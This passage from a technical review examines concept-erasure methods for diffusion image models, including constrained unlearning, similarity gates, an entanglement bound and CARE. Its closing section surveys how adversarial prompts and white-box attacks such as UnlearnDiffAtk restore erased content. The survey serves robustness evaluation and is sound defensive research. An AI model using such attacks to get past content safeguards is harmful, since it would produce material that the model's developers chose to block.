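A limit on $L_{pr}$ works like a damage budget. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, use something closer to a leakage budget. They keep the new model as near as possible to the original while requiring a minimum distance from each target. The distance is the KL divergence $D(p \,\Vert\, q)$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With $q$ for the original model's images, $q_i$ for images of target $i$ and $p$ for the new model's images, the problem is

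$$\min_p\; D(p \,\Vert\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p \,\Vert\, q_i) \ge b_i \;\text{ for every target } i$$

For a single target the solution is

$$p \propto \frac{q^{\,1/(1-\lambda)}}{q_1^{\,\lambda/(1-\lambda)}}$$

Setting $\eta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$ turns this into $q^{1+\eta}/q_1^{\eta}$, the distribution ESD aims for. ESD's strength $\eta$ is therefore a transformed Lagrange multiplier. Strengths of 1, 3 and 10 correspond to $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.75 and 0.91. A developer using ESD picks $\eta$ and finds out afterwards how far the model has moved from the target, whereas the constrained version computes $\eta$ from a chosen distance.

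Two variants change how the framework measures separation. One reverses the KL divergence, which suits removing particular memorised pictures because it needs only samples of them. The other caps the average likelihood of the generated images under the target's distribution. Khalafi and colleagues prove strong duality for all three versions, so in practice adjusting the multipliers leads to the true constrained optimum, even though the KL constraints are not convex.

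The proof assumes optimization over all probability distributions, or over networks flexible enough to represent them, so a real network with a small trained add-on may not reach the optimum. Khalafi and colleagues expect the gap to be large when the limits are aggressive or when the retained and erased concepts are closely entangled, which are the cases where choosing a strength is hardest. The symptoms they list are limits that stay violated, multipliers that oscillate, and erasure that stops improving as the limit tightens.

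The strongest argument for constraints comes from erasing several targets at once. Each target gets its own multiplier, which grows until that target meets its limit. Khalafi and colleagues tested this by removing three memorised faces from a model trained on celebrity photographs. The algorithm gave larger weights to the faces that were harder to remove. At the same level of removal, the resulting model drifted less from the original than one trained with equal weights.

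Their evidence on text-to-image models is more limited. In the test with several concepts, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained no weights, and instead adjusted the multipliers directly and combined the existing model's predictions. They did train the likelihood version, using a small distilled version of Stable Diffusion. It removed horses from images of cowboys and retained the cowboys better than an ESD-style baseline at similar levels of removal. But the loss "sometimes diverges", and the published curve includes only the runs that converged. Without the number of failures, a developer cannot tell how many attempts it would take to get a usable model. If the failures occurred mostly at the strict limits, the curve also makes the method look better than it is.

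Khalafi and colleagues argue that a limit is easier to interpret than a weight. This is true of the likelihood version, where a limit might be "at most 80% of the original level". The argument is less convincing for KL divergence, because few people could say what an image would look like at five times the original average divergence. To draw their trade-off curves, Khalafi and colleagues tried 26 limits for the likelihood version and 11 for the version with several concepts, so each point still depended on a chosen limit.

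### Gates that respond to the prompt

Constrained training produces one model with the same erasure strength for every prompt. A gate instead measures how close each prompt is to the target concept and scales the edit accordingly, so the edit can have almost no effect on an unrelated prompt, such as a request for a lighthouse.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, gate a projection method called AdaVD. It works on the value vectors in cross-attention, which carry what each word adds to the picture. For a prompt word with value $v$ and a target with value $v_t$, the edit is

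$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{v_t \cdot v}{v_t \cdot v_t}\,v_t, \qquad \delta = \frac{m}{1 + e^{-p(u - \kappa)}}$$

Here $u$ is the cosine similarity between $v$ and $v_t$, which is 1 when they point the same way. The shift factor $\delta$ serves as the steering strength $\beta$, where 1 gives a projection and 2 gives a reflection. It rises from near 0 to its maximum $m$ as $u$ passes the threshold $\kappa$, and $p$ sets how steeply it rises.

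The settings for objects, styles and celebrities are $m = 2$, $p = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.93$. Mickey Mouse has a similarity of 0.65 to Snoopy, which is high for a concept that should survive. The formula gives these strengths at three thresholds.

| Similarity to target | $\kappa = 0.6$ | $\kappa = 0.7$ | $\kappa = 0.93$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (Mickey Mouse) | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.09 |
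| 0.95 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| 1.00 (the target's own name) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With the threshold $\kappa$ set to 0.6, the method applies the same reflection to Mickey as to Snoopy, but at 0.93 it applies none to Mickey. When Wang and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the higher threshold, the FID between Mickey images before and after erasure was 5.72, compared with 33.06 for the next best method. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.51 to 20.28, the lowest of any method they tested.

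The gate works separately on each word and in each layer, so a single similarity per concept is a simplification. Wang and colleagues found that at $\kappa = 0.7$ a gentler slope changed Mickey's images less. If every similarity were 0.65, it would have changed them more, so some parts of a Mickey prompt must have a similarity to Snoopy above 0.65.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, apply a gate once, to the embedding of the whole prompt, before denoising begins. They take the direction from an empty prompt to the target's name and measure its cosine similarity $u$ to the prompt's embedding. The presence score is

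$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-\kappa)/w}}$$

with $w = 0.02$. If $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5, the prompt passes unchanged. Otherwise the method subtracts $\hat\rho$ times the target's direction. If several targets are present, it encodes their names together as one phrase, so that it does not subtract what they share more than once.

The benefit shows up on ordinary prompts. After Xiong and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles, FID and CLIP score on 30,000 everyday captions were identical to the unedited model's, at 14.04 and 31.34, so the gate evidently stayed shut on nearly all of them. In their nudity set-up, the scores changed to 12.2 and 30.75, so the method altered ordinary images there, and the images matched their captions slightly less well.

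The second version of *SHIFT* also uses a gate, which scales the steering by the prompt's clipped similarity to the target. This gate has no cut-off, but the overall strength $\gamma$ still has to be chosen. Because $\gamma$ had to be nine times as large with the gate as without it, the gate probably averaged about 0.11 on the I2P prompts.

### What a gate assumes about the prompt

A gate can respond only to what the text encoder captures. It assumes that prompts that produce the target are close to it in embedding space and that other prompts are not. Xiong and colleagues formally assume that, with high probability, prompts containing the target have similarities above $\kappa$ by some margin, and the rest have similarities below it by the same margin. With $w = 0.02$, the presence score comes within 5% of 0 or 1 only if the similarity is at least 0.06 from the threshold, so the two groups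 of prompts need a gap of about 0.12.

This assumption is less reliable for unsafe content because prompts often imply it without naming it. Xiong and colleagues listed four related words as targets for nudity, and the gate alone still left 47 detections on I2P. Wang and colleagues changed their threshold and used a gentler slope for nudity, which removed about 85% of the detected items. They also showed AdaVD removing rain and fog from scenes whose prompts mention neither, but only in example images.

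A diffusion model can draw the target even when the prompt contains no trace of it. For example, a model that has learned that roads have trees beside them may draw trees when asked for a road. Xiong and colleagues therefore run a detector on the finished image and, if it finds the target, generate the image again with a stronger edit. This cut the number of detections from 47 to one. The check raised the average time per image on I2P from 3.21 to 4.09 seconds, and an image that needs a second pass takes 6.43 seconds.

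The single remaining detection is less impressive than it looks, because NudeNet was used both inside the loop and to score the final images. The loop regenerates images that NudeNet flags, and any nudity NudeNet misses would also be missed in the final score. For objects, Xiong and colleagues used a separate detector for the final score. The second pass cut the share of reworded prompts that still produced the target object from 6.4% to 2.0%, while accuracy on other objects fell from 87.4% to 85.6%. They attribute most of that loss to detector errors, such as mistaking a truck for a car. The image check also adds another setting, its confidence threshold.

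An attacker can also break the assumption on purpose, for example with an attack that does not use the text, which leaves a text-based gate nothing to measure.

### Calibrating the threshold

Xiong and colleagues kept $w$ and the 0.5 cut-off fixed but set $\kappa$ separately for each task. Across their five set-ups, $\kappa$ ranged from −0.30 to −0.06, with −0.12 for everyday objects and −0.06 for nudity. These differences are large compared with $w$, though small on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt with a similarity of −0.08 would get 88% of the full subtraction under the object threshold and none under the nudity threshold.

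The sensitivity tests support the same conclusion. Results on objects hardly changed as $w$ went from 0.02 to 1.0, while $\kappa$ had a strong effect, with the best values between about −0.12 and −0.06. At $w = 1$, a prompt just over the threshold gets only about half the subtraction. If the cut-off stayed at 0.5 in that test, half the subtraction worked about as well as all of it, and the results depended mainly on whether the gate opened. Those tests used the same kind of object benchmark as the main results, so the threshold may fit that benchmark better than it would fit other people's prompts.

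To calibrate $\kappa$, a developer collects prompts that contain the target and prompts that do not, and compares their similarities. Suppose the similarities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, centred on 0 for target prompts and −0.16 for the others. A threshold of −0.08 misses 2.3% of target prompts and needlessly edits 2.3% of the rest. At −0.12 it misses only 0.13% but needlessly edits 15.9%. If one request in a hundred contains the target, then over 10,000 requests the lower threshold prevents about two leaks and adds about 1,350 needless edits. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a leak is at least 600 times as bad as a needless edit. Choosing $\kappa$ therefore involves the same kind of trade-off as choosing the strength, and still depends on the relative harm of the two errors and the mix of requests.

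As with a leakage budget, the sample size limits how strict a developer can be. Even if 100 target prompts all open the gate, the true miss rate could be about 3%. A miss is also more serious here than under a fixed strength, because a prompt that falls below the cut-off gets no erasure.

Thresholds do not transfer well between concepts or models either. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, which erases concepts without training, uses gate thresholds from 0.35 to 0.6 depending on the concept and the model, and leaves automatic threshold selection to future work.

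### Choosing when to act

An edit can apply at only some denoising steps. Early steps mostly settle the layout of a picture and later ones fill in detail, so an edit confined to the steps that matter for the target concept could leave more of the image unchanged. SDErasure and Key Step Concept Unlearning both select these steps.

A text-based gate cannot time the erasure. In Stable Diffusion, the prompt's embedding and the matrices that turn it into values stay the same throughout generation. For a given word and layer, AdaVD's $\delta$ is therefore the same at every step, however much of the target has already appeared. The timing has to be based on the half-finished image or on a schedule fixed beforehand.

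Any such rule needs a score for how much each step contributes to the target, and either a cut-off on that score or a number of steps to keep. This cut-off also controls strength. Ahn and colleagues got stronger erasure and more distortion by starting their run-time nudges earlier, without changing their size. A developer who automates the size of an edit but picks its time window by hand therefore still has to test a range of windows.

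## Must strong erasure damage other concepts?

All the selection rules and automatic methods above work within a trade-off between erasure and retention. How much a better method could reduce that trade-off, and whether any method could remove it, depends on why erasure damages neighbouring concepts.

Erasure mostly damages concepts related to the target. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how erasing each of a set of concepts affected all the others. Erasure strongly affected only related concepts, except for two that the model already drew poorly, which got worse whatever the target was. The damage to related concepts can be large. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, every method that erased "cup" cut accuracy on cups to under 10%, but accuracy on wine glasses also fell, from over 90% to under 50%.

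One explanation is entanglement. If a model represents cups and wine glasses similarly, an edit that removes one will disturb the other. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that networks had more trouble forgetting training examples whose internal representations overlapped with those of examples they were meant to keep. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use a theorem to argue that any method that robustly erases a concept must disturb the concepts that overlap with it.

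### Measuring the overlap

For each prompt $p$, the team records the cross-attention output in the middle of the network at step 25 of 50 and averages it over the image. The result is one vector, $\Phi(p)$. A concept's region is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images show that concept. The team then widens each region to include every point within a distance $\rho$ of it. With $R_u$ for the widened region of the target and $R_c$ for those of the other concepts, the entanglement coefficient is

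$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\big)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

$\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. It ranges from 0, where no other concept overlaps the target's region, to 1, where other concepts cover all of it. AdaVD uses the same letter for its gate threshold, which is unrelated.

Computing volumes directly is infeasible in a space with this many dimensions, so the team estimates $\kappa$ from samples. They fill 50 prompt templates with the names of the target, ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts, then keep the neighbours whose average vectors lie close to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's vectors whose distance to at least one vector from these neighbours is no more than the median distance between the target's own vectors.

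On Stable Diffusion 1.4 this gives 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. Castle has six neighbours, including fortress and palace, and horse has seven, so the number of neighbours does not explain the difference.

### The lower bound

The theorem relates $\varepsilon$, the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the edit, to $\gamma$, the average distance the edit moves the vectors of prompts for other concepts.

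It rests on two stated assumptions. The first is smoothness. If a prompt's vector moves by some distance, the probability that the image shows a given concept changes by at most $L$ times that distance. The second is that an edit that erases the target robustly must move every vector in the target's region by at least some minimum, $\Delta$. The bound is then

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

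The proof has four steps.

1. Take a prompt that always drew the target. After the edit it does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability has dropped by at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. By smoothness, the prompt's vector must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. This gives a value for the minimum $\Delta$.
3. Other concepts occupy a share $\kappa$ of the target's widened region. Suppose that at least a share $\kappa$ of their prompts land in this overlap, and that everything in the overlap moves by at least $\Delta$ too.
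4. The average movement for other concepts is then at least $\kappa\Delta$, which is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

To estimate $L$, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on the unedited model, and no pair exceeded $L = 0.174$. If a developer wants horses to appear at most 5% of the time, each horse prompt must move by at least $0.95/0.174 = 5.5$, and other concepts must move by at least $0.81 \times 5.5 = 4.4$ on average. If the developer accepts horses half the time, the minimum for other concepts falls to 2.3. Erasing castle to the 5% limit requires other concepts to move by at least 1.5 on average. For comparison, the fine-tuning method TRUST moved horse prompts by 15.8, neighbours such as pony and donkey by 8.8, and unrelated concepts by 3.1.

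It follows that perfect erasure with no movement at all elsewhere is impossible whenever $\kappa$ is above zero.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

To test the theorem, the team erased each of the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods. CLIP assigned each image one of 65 labels. Erasure is the share of images from prompts naming the target that received some other label. Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on prompts naming the neighbours, as a percentage of the unedited model's. Both measures are averaged over the five targets.

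| Method | Type | Erasure (%) | Neighbour preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | closed-form | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | run-time | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EraseDiff | fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | adversarial fine-tuning | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | run-time | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron (four targets) | run-time | 78.4 | 59.0 |
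| SLD | run-time | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | closed-form | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | adversarial fine-tuning | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method scores above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbours, though TRUST comes closest. STEREO, which trains against attacks, erases its targets almost completely but also destroys most of their neighbours. Its five per-target erasure scores average 98.5, so the 99.8 in the summary looks like an error. Chatthee and colleagues also found that STEREO resisted attacks better than their own method but preserved much less. Twelve of the thirteen methods kept more than 85% of unrelated concepts such as cactus and jellyfish, so the damage falls mainly on neighbours.

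The theorem also predicts more damage where $\kappa$ is higher. This is neighbour preservation by target for four of the methods.

| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 98.2 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 82.0 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 97.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
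| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 84.2 |

Both adversarially trained methods follow the prediction exactly. ESD and SEOT do not. ESD preserves the neighbours of dog best of all, but it removed only 75% of dogs. The bound is looser when erasure is weak, so the results for ESD and SEOT do not refute it.

Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with $\kappa$ estimates between 0.37 and 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between $\kappa$ and neighbour preservation works out at about −0.81 for STEREO and −0.15 for ESD. In the results reported by target, methods passed both cut-offs only on castle and snake, the two targets with the lowest $\kappa$. This is good evidence that entanglement matters, at least for object concepts and aggressive methods.

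### From volume to prompts

The proof needs more than the two stated assumptions, and the extra steps are the weak ones. Step 3 needs a large share of the other concepts' prompts to land in the overlap, but $\kappa$ measures how much of the target's region the other concepts cover, and the two can be very different. For example, if the regions are intervals on a line, with the target running from 0 to 1 and a single neighbour from 0.1 to 10, the neighbour covers 90% of the target, so $\kappa = 0.9$, but only 9% of the neighbour lies in the overlap.

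Wang and colleagues close this gap by assuming that other concepts' prompts fall in the overlap at least in proportion to $\kappa$. They state this assumption only in the full proof, and it conflicts with their own observation that unrelated concepts add almost nothing to the overlap. The damage $\gamma$ is an average over all other concepts, and horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other labels on their list. Even if every neighbour prompt landed in the horse region, that would be 11% of prompts, while the proof requires 81%. With 11%, the minimum movement in the horse example drops from 4.4 to 0.6.

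Averaging over only the neighbours would avoid this dilution, but someone would still have to measure how many neighbour prompts land in the target's region, because the estimate of $\kappa$ does not show this.

### Must every activation move?

For a prompt that reliably drew horses, the minimum movement follows from smoothness. The proof extends this minimum "by continuity" to a donkey prompt, which lies in the widened region because its vector is close to some horse vector. But a donkey prompt that never drew a horse already meets the erasure requirement, and the smoothness assumption doesn't imply that it must move.

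The theorem also sets no upper limit on the radius $\rho$. If the radius is large enough, every region overlaps every other, so $\kappa$ is 1 for any target and the bound is the same for castle as for dog. The extension to nearby points must therefore fail at some radius, and Wang and colleagues do not show that it holds at the radius they use.

An edit can also treat two nearby vectors differently, for example with a gate that opens for "horse" but stays closed for "donkey". Whether a gate can do this depends on the text encoder. The team found no measurable overlap for any of the five main targets in T5, a text encoder that FLUX uses, but complete overlap for nine of ten concepts in the CLIP text embeddings of Stable Diffusion XL. A gate that uses T5 embeddings may therefore separate neighbours more easily, at least when the prompt names the concept.

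SEOT rewrites the text embedding at run time, and it removed castles from 98% of images. But the team left it out of one set of displacement measurements because its changes did not register at the layer they were measuring. If the castle disappears while the vector hardly moves, the theorem's smoothness assumption fails at that layer for any reasonable $L$, so the theorem does not cover SEOT there.

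### Movement is not damage

The theorem gives a lower bound on how far vectors move, but not on visible damage. Smoothness limits how much an image can change when its vector moves a given distance, but it sets no minimum, so a vector can move a long way without harming the image. In the team's displacement measurements, erasing castle with ESD moved the neighbours' vectors by 128 on average and preserved 83% of the neighbours, while STEREO moved them by 76 and preserved 32%. For dog, the two methods moved the neighbours almost equally far (235 for ESD and 257 for STEREO), but ESD preserved 93.5% of them and STEREO 1.8%.

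The same measurements give close numerical support for the bound on STEREO when $\kappa$ and the movement come from different layers, but the theorem needs both from the same layer. Wang and colleagues took $\kappa$ from the middle layer and the movement from a later one. They then solved the bound for $L$ on each of the five targets and got nearly equal values, between 0.0032 and 0.0035, as they would for a method exactly on the bound. With their estimates of $\kappa$ for the later layer (0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat, 0.61 for horse, 0.91 for bear and 0.76 for dog), the implied $L$ varies much more, from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

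### Is a labrador collateral damage?

The five neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all of which are dogs, and the neighbours of "horse" include mare, stallion and foal. If a developer wants the model to draw no dogs, it should not draw beagles either, and STEREO's score of 1.8 is close to ideal. ESD does reasonably well if the developer only wants the word "dog" to stop working. The experiment counts losing the ability to draw beagles as damage because CLIP has separate labels for "dog" and "beagle".

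The successes have the same ambiguity. All seven neighbours of "snake" are kinds of snake, including cobra and python. ESD passed both cut-offs for "snake" because the model no longer drew snakes on request but still drew cobras, and few people would call that erasing snakes.

This points to a weaker result that needs none of the volume assumptions. Let $h(q)$ be the probability that a prompt $q$ for some other concept drew the target before the edit. Robust erasure and smoothness alone give

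$$\gamma \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max(0,\; h(q)-\varepsilon)\big]}{L}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over those prompts. Prompts must move if they used to draw the target. Beagle prompts always draw dogs, so erasing dogs must affect them. Donkey prompts rarely draw horses, so this argument guarantees them almost no damage. Whatever harm donkeys suffer in practice comes from how current methods work and how the model represents animals, and a better method could in principle avoid it.

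### How much the experiment covers

All ten targets are ordinary objects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test artistic styles, identities or harmful content, which are the main concepts people want to erase.

Their estimate of $\kappa$ also depends on the layer and denoising step. Across six layers it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 for castle and from 0.36 to 0.78 for cat. At denoising step 10, castle scores 0.77, barely below horse at 0.80. The ranking of the five targets is more stable across layers, with a rank correlation of at least 0.80 between the middle layer and each of the others. One of their robustness checks cannot be right as reported. They say that castle's estimate stays at 0.27 when a stricter rule leaves it with one neighbour, but also that no single neighbour covers more than 12% of castle.

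Results on other models are mixed. On Stable Diffusion XL, castle's estimate is 0.72, and ESD's neighbour preservation fell in line with $\kappa$ on the three targets tested. On FLUX, the estimate is useless because it is close to 1 even for airplane and teapot. ESD still severely damaged neighbours on FLUX, preserving only 36% to 41% of them, while more than 95% of unrelated concepts remained intact.

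The experiment also ran each method at only one strength. ESD used $\eta = 5$ for 200 steps, and UCE had no list of concepts to preserve. The experiment therefore has at most thirteen operating points per target and no trade-off curves. A sweep over strengths might let TRUST meet the cut-offs of 90 and 80, since it misses by under four points and the cut-offs are arbitrary.

### Aiming the edit better

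If neighbours suffer because an edit removes what they share with the target, an edit could try to remove only what is distinctive. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, do this with a method called CARE. It keeps AdaVD's gated edit but changes the direction that the edit removes, which in AdaVD is the target's value vector $t$. CARE first collects value vectors $b_1, \dots, b_M$ for a few concepts worth keeping, called anchors. It then replaces $t$ with

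$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} b_m b_m^\top + \nu I\Big)^{-1} t$$

The inverse shrinks the directions in which the anchors are strong. The parameter $\nu$ (the paper's $\gamma$) sets the strength. Lowering $\nu$ protects the anchors more. When $\nu$ is large, the anchors have no effect and CARE becomes AdaVD.

Suppose the first coordinate represents what is distinctive about Snoopy and the second what all cartoon characters share. Let Snoopy be $t = (1, 1)$, with a single anchor at $(0, 1)$. A neighbour at $(0, 1)$ has none of Snoopy's distinctive part. With the gate fully open at strength 1, AdaVD moves the neighbour to $(-0.5, 0.5)$. With $\nu = 0.2$, CARE's direction is $(5, 0.83)$, and the neighbour moves only to $(-0.16, 0.97)$. CARE moves Snoopy to $(-0.14, 0.81)$, so Snoopy loses its distinctive part but keeps most of the shared part.

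In Upman and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE erased Snoopy more strongly than AdaVD did and damaged other concepts less. Snoopy's CLIP score was 19.42 with CARE and 20.28 with AdaVD. The FID between images before and after the edit was 4.43 with CARE and 5.72 with AdaVD for Mickey Mouse, and 7.42 and 8.56 for SpongeBob. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE again preserved the remaining concepts better, but it erased Mickey less. His CLIP score was 26.57 before the edit, 19.93 with AdaVD and 22.55 with CARE, so CARE achieved about 60% of AdaVD's reduction.

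In the fuller results, SpongeBob's CLIP score under CARE fell from 27.30 to 22.74 when only Snoopy was erased, a bigger drop than the one that counted as erasing Mickey. AdaVD left SpongeBob at 27.25. CARE's drop is hard to reconcile with an FID of 7.42, which suggests that the SpongeBob images hardly changed, and with SpongeBob's normal score of 27.24 when Mickey was erased as well. At least one of these figures is probably wrong. If it is the FID, CARE damaged neighbouring concepts in its best test.

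The sweep over $\nu$ is more reassuring. Lower is better in every column.

| $\nu$ | Bruce Lee erased (CLIP) | Tom Cruise kept (FID) | Melania Trump erased (CLIP) | Anne Hathaway kept (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 | 29.46 | 4.21 |
| 0.1 | 30.01 | 4.42 | 29.39 | 4.35 |
| 0.2 | 17.19 | 6.53 | 21.59 | 5.09 |
| 0.5 | 17.27 | 7.56 | 21.17 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 17.65 | 10.06 | 20.99 | 5.33 |
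| AdaVD | 18.95 | 11.72 | 22.33 | 6.93 |

At strengths from 0.2 to 1, CARE beats AdaVD on both measures for both people, so AdaVD's results were not the best possible. Between 0.1 and 0.2, erasure goes from almost none to nearly complete, so a coarse grid can miss this threshold too.

Results from two other methods support a similar conclusion. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) suppress the target's directions, add back part of what it shares with its neighbours, and then blank out the image regions where traces of the target remain. In tests on closely related classes, a classifier never recognised the alpine sea holly after it was erased, and still recognised 82.1% of the other flowers. UCE also erased it completely, but the classifier then recognised only 61.6% of the other flowers. The Chesapeake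 Bay retriever was harder to erase. The classifier still recognised it in 16% of images, and recognised 79.1% of other dog breeds.

Sun and colleagues report erasing a concept with almost no damage to others. With OCE, CLIP's accuracy on "cat" fell to 0.15%, while its accuracy on nine other classes stayed at 98.7%. But those classes are broad ones such as airplane, deer and dog. On the same test, MACE and SPEED also erased cats almost completely and kept accuracy on the other classes at 98.5% or higher, so the test is too easy to show whether strong erasure damages closely related concepts.

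### Do the two cases conflict?

The theorem and the results above mostly concern different things. The theorem is about robust erasure, in which no prompt can bring the target back, while the results for CARE and the sea holly come from plain prompts that name the target. The type of prompt can matter a lot. For castle, SEOT passed both cut-offs, but on indirect prompts that mention a moat or a drawbridge and not a castle, the share of images showing a castle fell only from 9.5% to 6.5%.

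Methods can also do more damage than the limit requires. At nearly equal erasure of horse, SalUn preserved 39% of neighbours and AdvUnlearn 71%. Among methods that achieved at least 97% erasure of castle, preservation of neighbours ranged from 32% to 98%. These differences cannot come from $\kappa$, which is the same for all methods on a given target.

CARE's own algebra contains a version of the limit. As $\nu$ approaches zero, the method leaves any combination of anchor vectors unchanged, so it cannot erase a target that is itself such a combination. Upman and colleagues saw signs of this when they chose anchors closely related to Bruce Lee. Erasure was weaker, with a CLIP score of 22.88 for Bruce Lee afterward, against 17.19 with their usual anchors.

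*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies a more general version of the problem, using information theory to find how much a representation can retain once the target is perfectly erased. Its results don't show what happens to images when an imperfect edit leaks a few percent.

The best causal evidence comes from language models. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia with a procedure that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. They then used the same three methods and the same data to make each model forget biology. At equal forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one under two of the methods. Under the third, the most entangled model lost only 1.3 times as much, and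 the error bars overlapped. The training procedure may have changed more than entanglement, but differences in data or forgetting method can't explain the results. The experiment suggests that entanglement worsens the trade-off by an amount that depends on the method, which fits the image results better than a fixed minimum of damage does.

### What $\kappa$ could tell an owner

A model's owner can estimate $\kappa$ before erasing anything. The estimate takes about 700 prompts per target (50 each for the target, ten candidates and three unrelated concepts), and the network only has to run to the halfway step. Wang and colleagues propose using $\kappa$ to diagnose which targets can be erased cleanly.

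The list of neighbours may be the most useful result, because it gives the owner a retention test suited to the target. The owner must also decide, before choosing a strength, which neighbours count as part of the target. An owner who wants the model to generate no dogs should move labradors from the retention test to the erasure test.

The number is useful for roughly sorting concepts within one model. An owner with a low estimate can reasonably demand both strong erasure and intact neighbouring concepts, and can blame the method if it fails, as STEREO did on castle. An owner with a high estimate should expect to give up some of one or the other, and should set aside more time for the sweep.

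Small differences in $\kappa$ do not reliably predict how many neighbouring concepts survive. Horse and bear differ by 0.01 in $\kappa$, but ESD preserved 81% of the neighbours of one and 58% of the other. The estimate also cannot be converted into a strength or an expected loss, because nobody has a trustworthy value of $L$. For a closed-form method that edits a model in under a minute, an owner would learn more by running the edit at a few strengths and testing the neighbours directly. The estimate is more useful before fine-tuning, which took the team about an hour of GPU time per method and target for a single setting.

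## What does an adaptive attacker do to the chosen setting?

Nearly all the erasure scores behind the choices so far come from static tests, which are fixed lists of prompts written without access to the edited model. An adaptive attacker uses the edited model to search for any input that still produces the target concept, and adjusts the search to whatever the edit blocks. The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test, and the gap varies by method, so the setting that scores best on a static test may do much worse than others under attack.

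### Static lists of adversarial prompts

A paper can report robustness to "adversarial prompts" after running only a static test. The usual example is Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts evade erasure in general but aren't tailored to the model under test. Komaei Koma and colleagues class it as a black-box attack, which doesn't need access to the model's weights. They class UnlearnDiffAtk as a white-box attack. It uses the edited model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, to search for a prompt that works on that particular model.

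*VisualErase* reports results for copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style. ESD and MACE performed similarly on static tests. When prompts named the style, a classifier recognised it in 2% of images from the ESD copy and 4% from the MACE copy. With Ring-A-Bell prompts, the rates were 6% and 4%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, an adaptive attack, they were 32% for ESD and 56% for MACE.

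A static prompt list can also become a weaker test when researchers reuse it on a new kind of model. *SACE* (2026) erases concepts from Infinity, an autoregressive generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine. No attack benchmark existed for such models, so the paper tests robustness with prompt lists made for diffusion models. On 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the unedited Infinity and the version edited with ESD-u both produced nudity 67.37% of the time, which shows that ESD-u failed. A low rate on the same list would be much weaker evidence that an erasure method worked, because an attacker who searched Infinity directly might find prompts that the list lacks.

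### What the attacker can reach

Attackers differ in what they can change and in what they need in order to change it.

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, from a fixed list | Ordinary use of the model | Ring-A-Bell |
| The prompt, by search | The edited model's gradients | UnlearnDiffAtk |
| The text embedding | The model's files and pictures of the target | Concept Inversion |
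| The starting noise or a half-finished image | Control of the denoising steps | Image inversion |
| The weights | The model's files and some computing power | Further training |

A robustness claim applies only to attackers with the kind of access allowed in the test. *TEA* (2026), an erasure method that retrains the text encoder, is unusually explicit about its threat model. This includes attackers who write prompts or optimise them with the model's gradients, but excludes those who change the weights.

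The relevant rows of the table depend on how the developer releases the model. Outsiders who use a model only through a company's website can change little besides the prompt. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone has every kind of access listed in the table. Erasure appeals mainly to developers who publish weights, so the white-box results are the relevant ones for them.

Some attacks also use the original, unedited model. Against Stable Diffusion 1.4 they are diagnostic tools rather than realistic threats, because anyone with the original can generate the target directly. For a model whose original is private, such attacks would be a threat only if the original leaked or a closely related model were public.

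### One target under four tests

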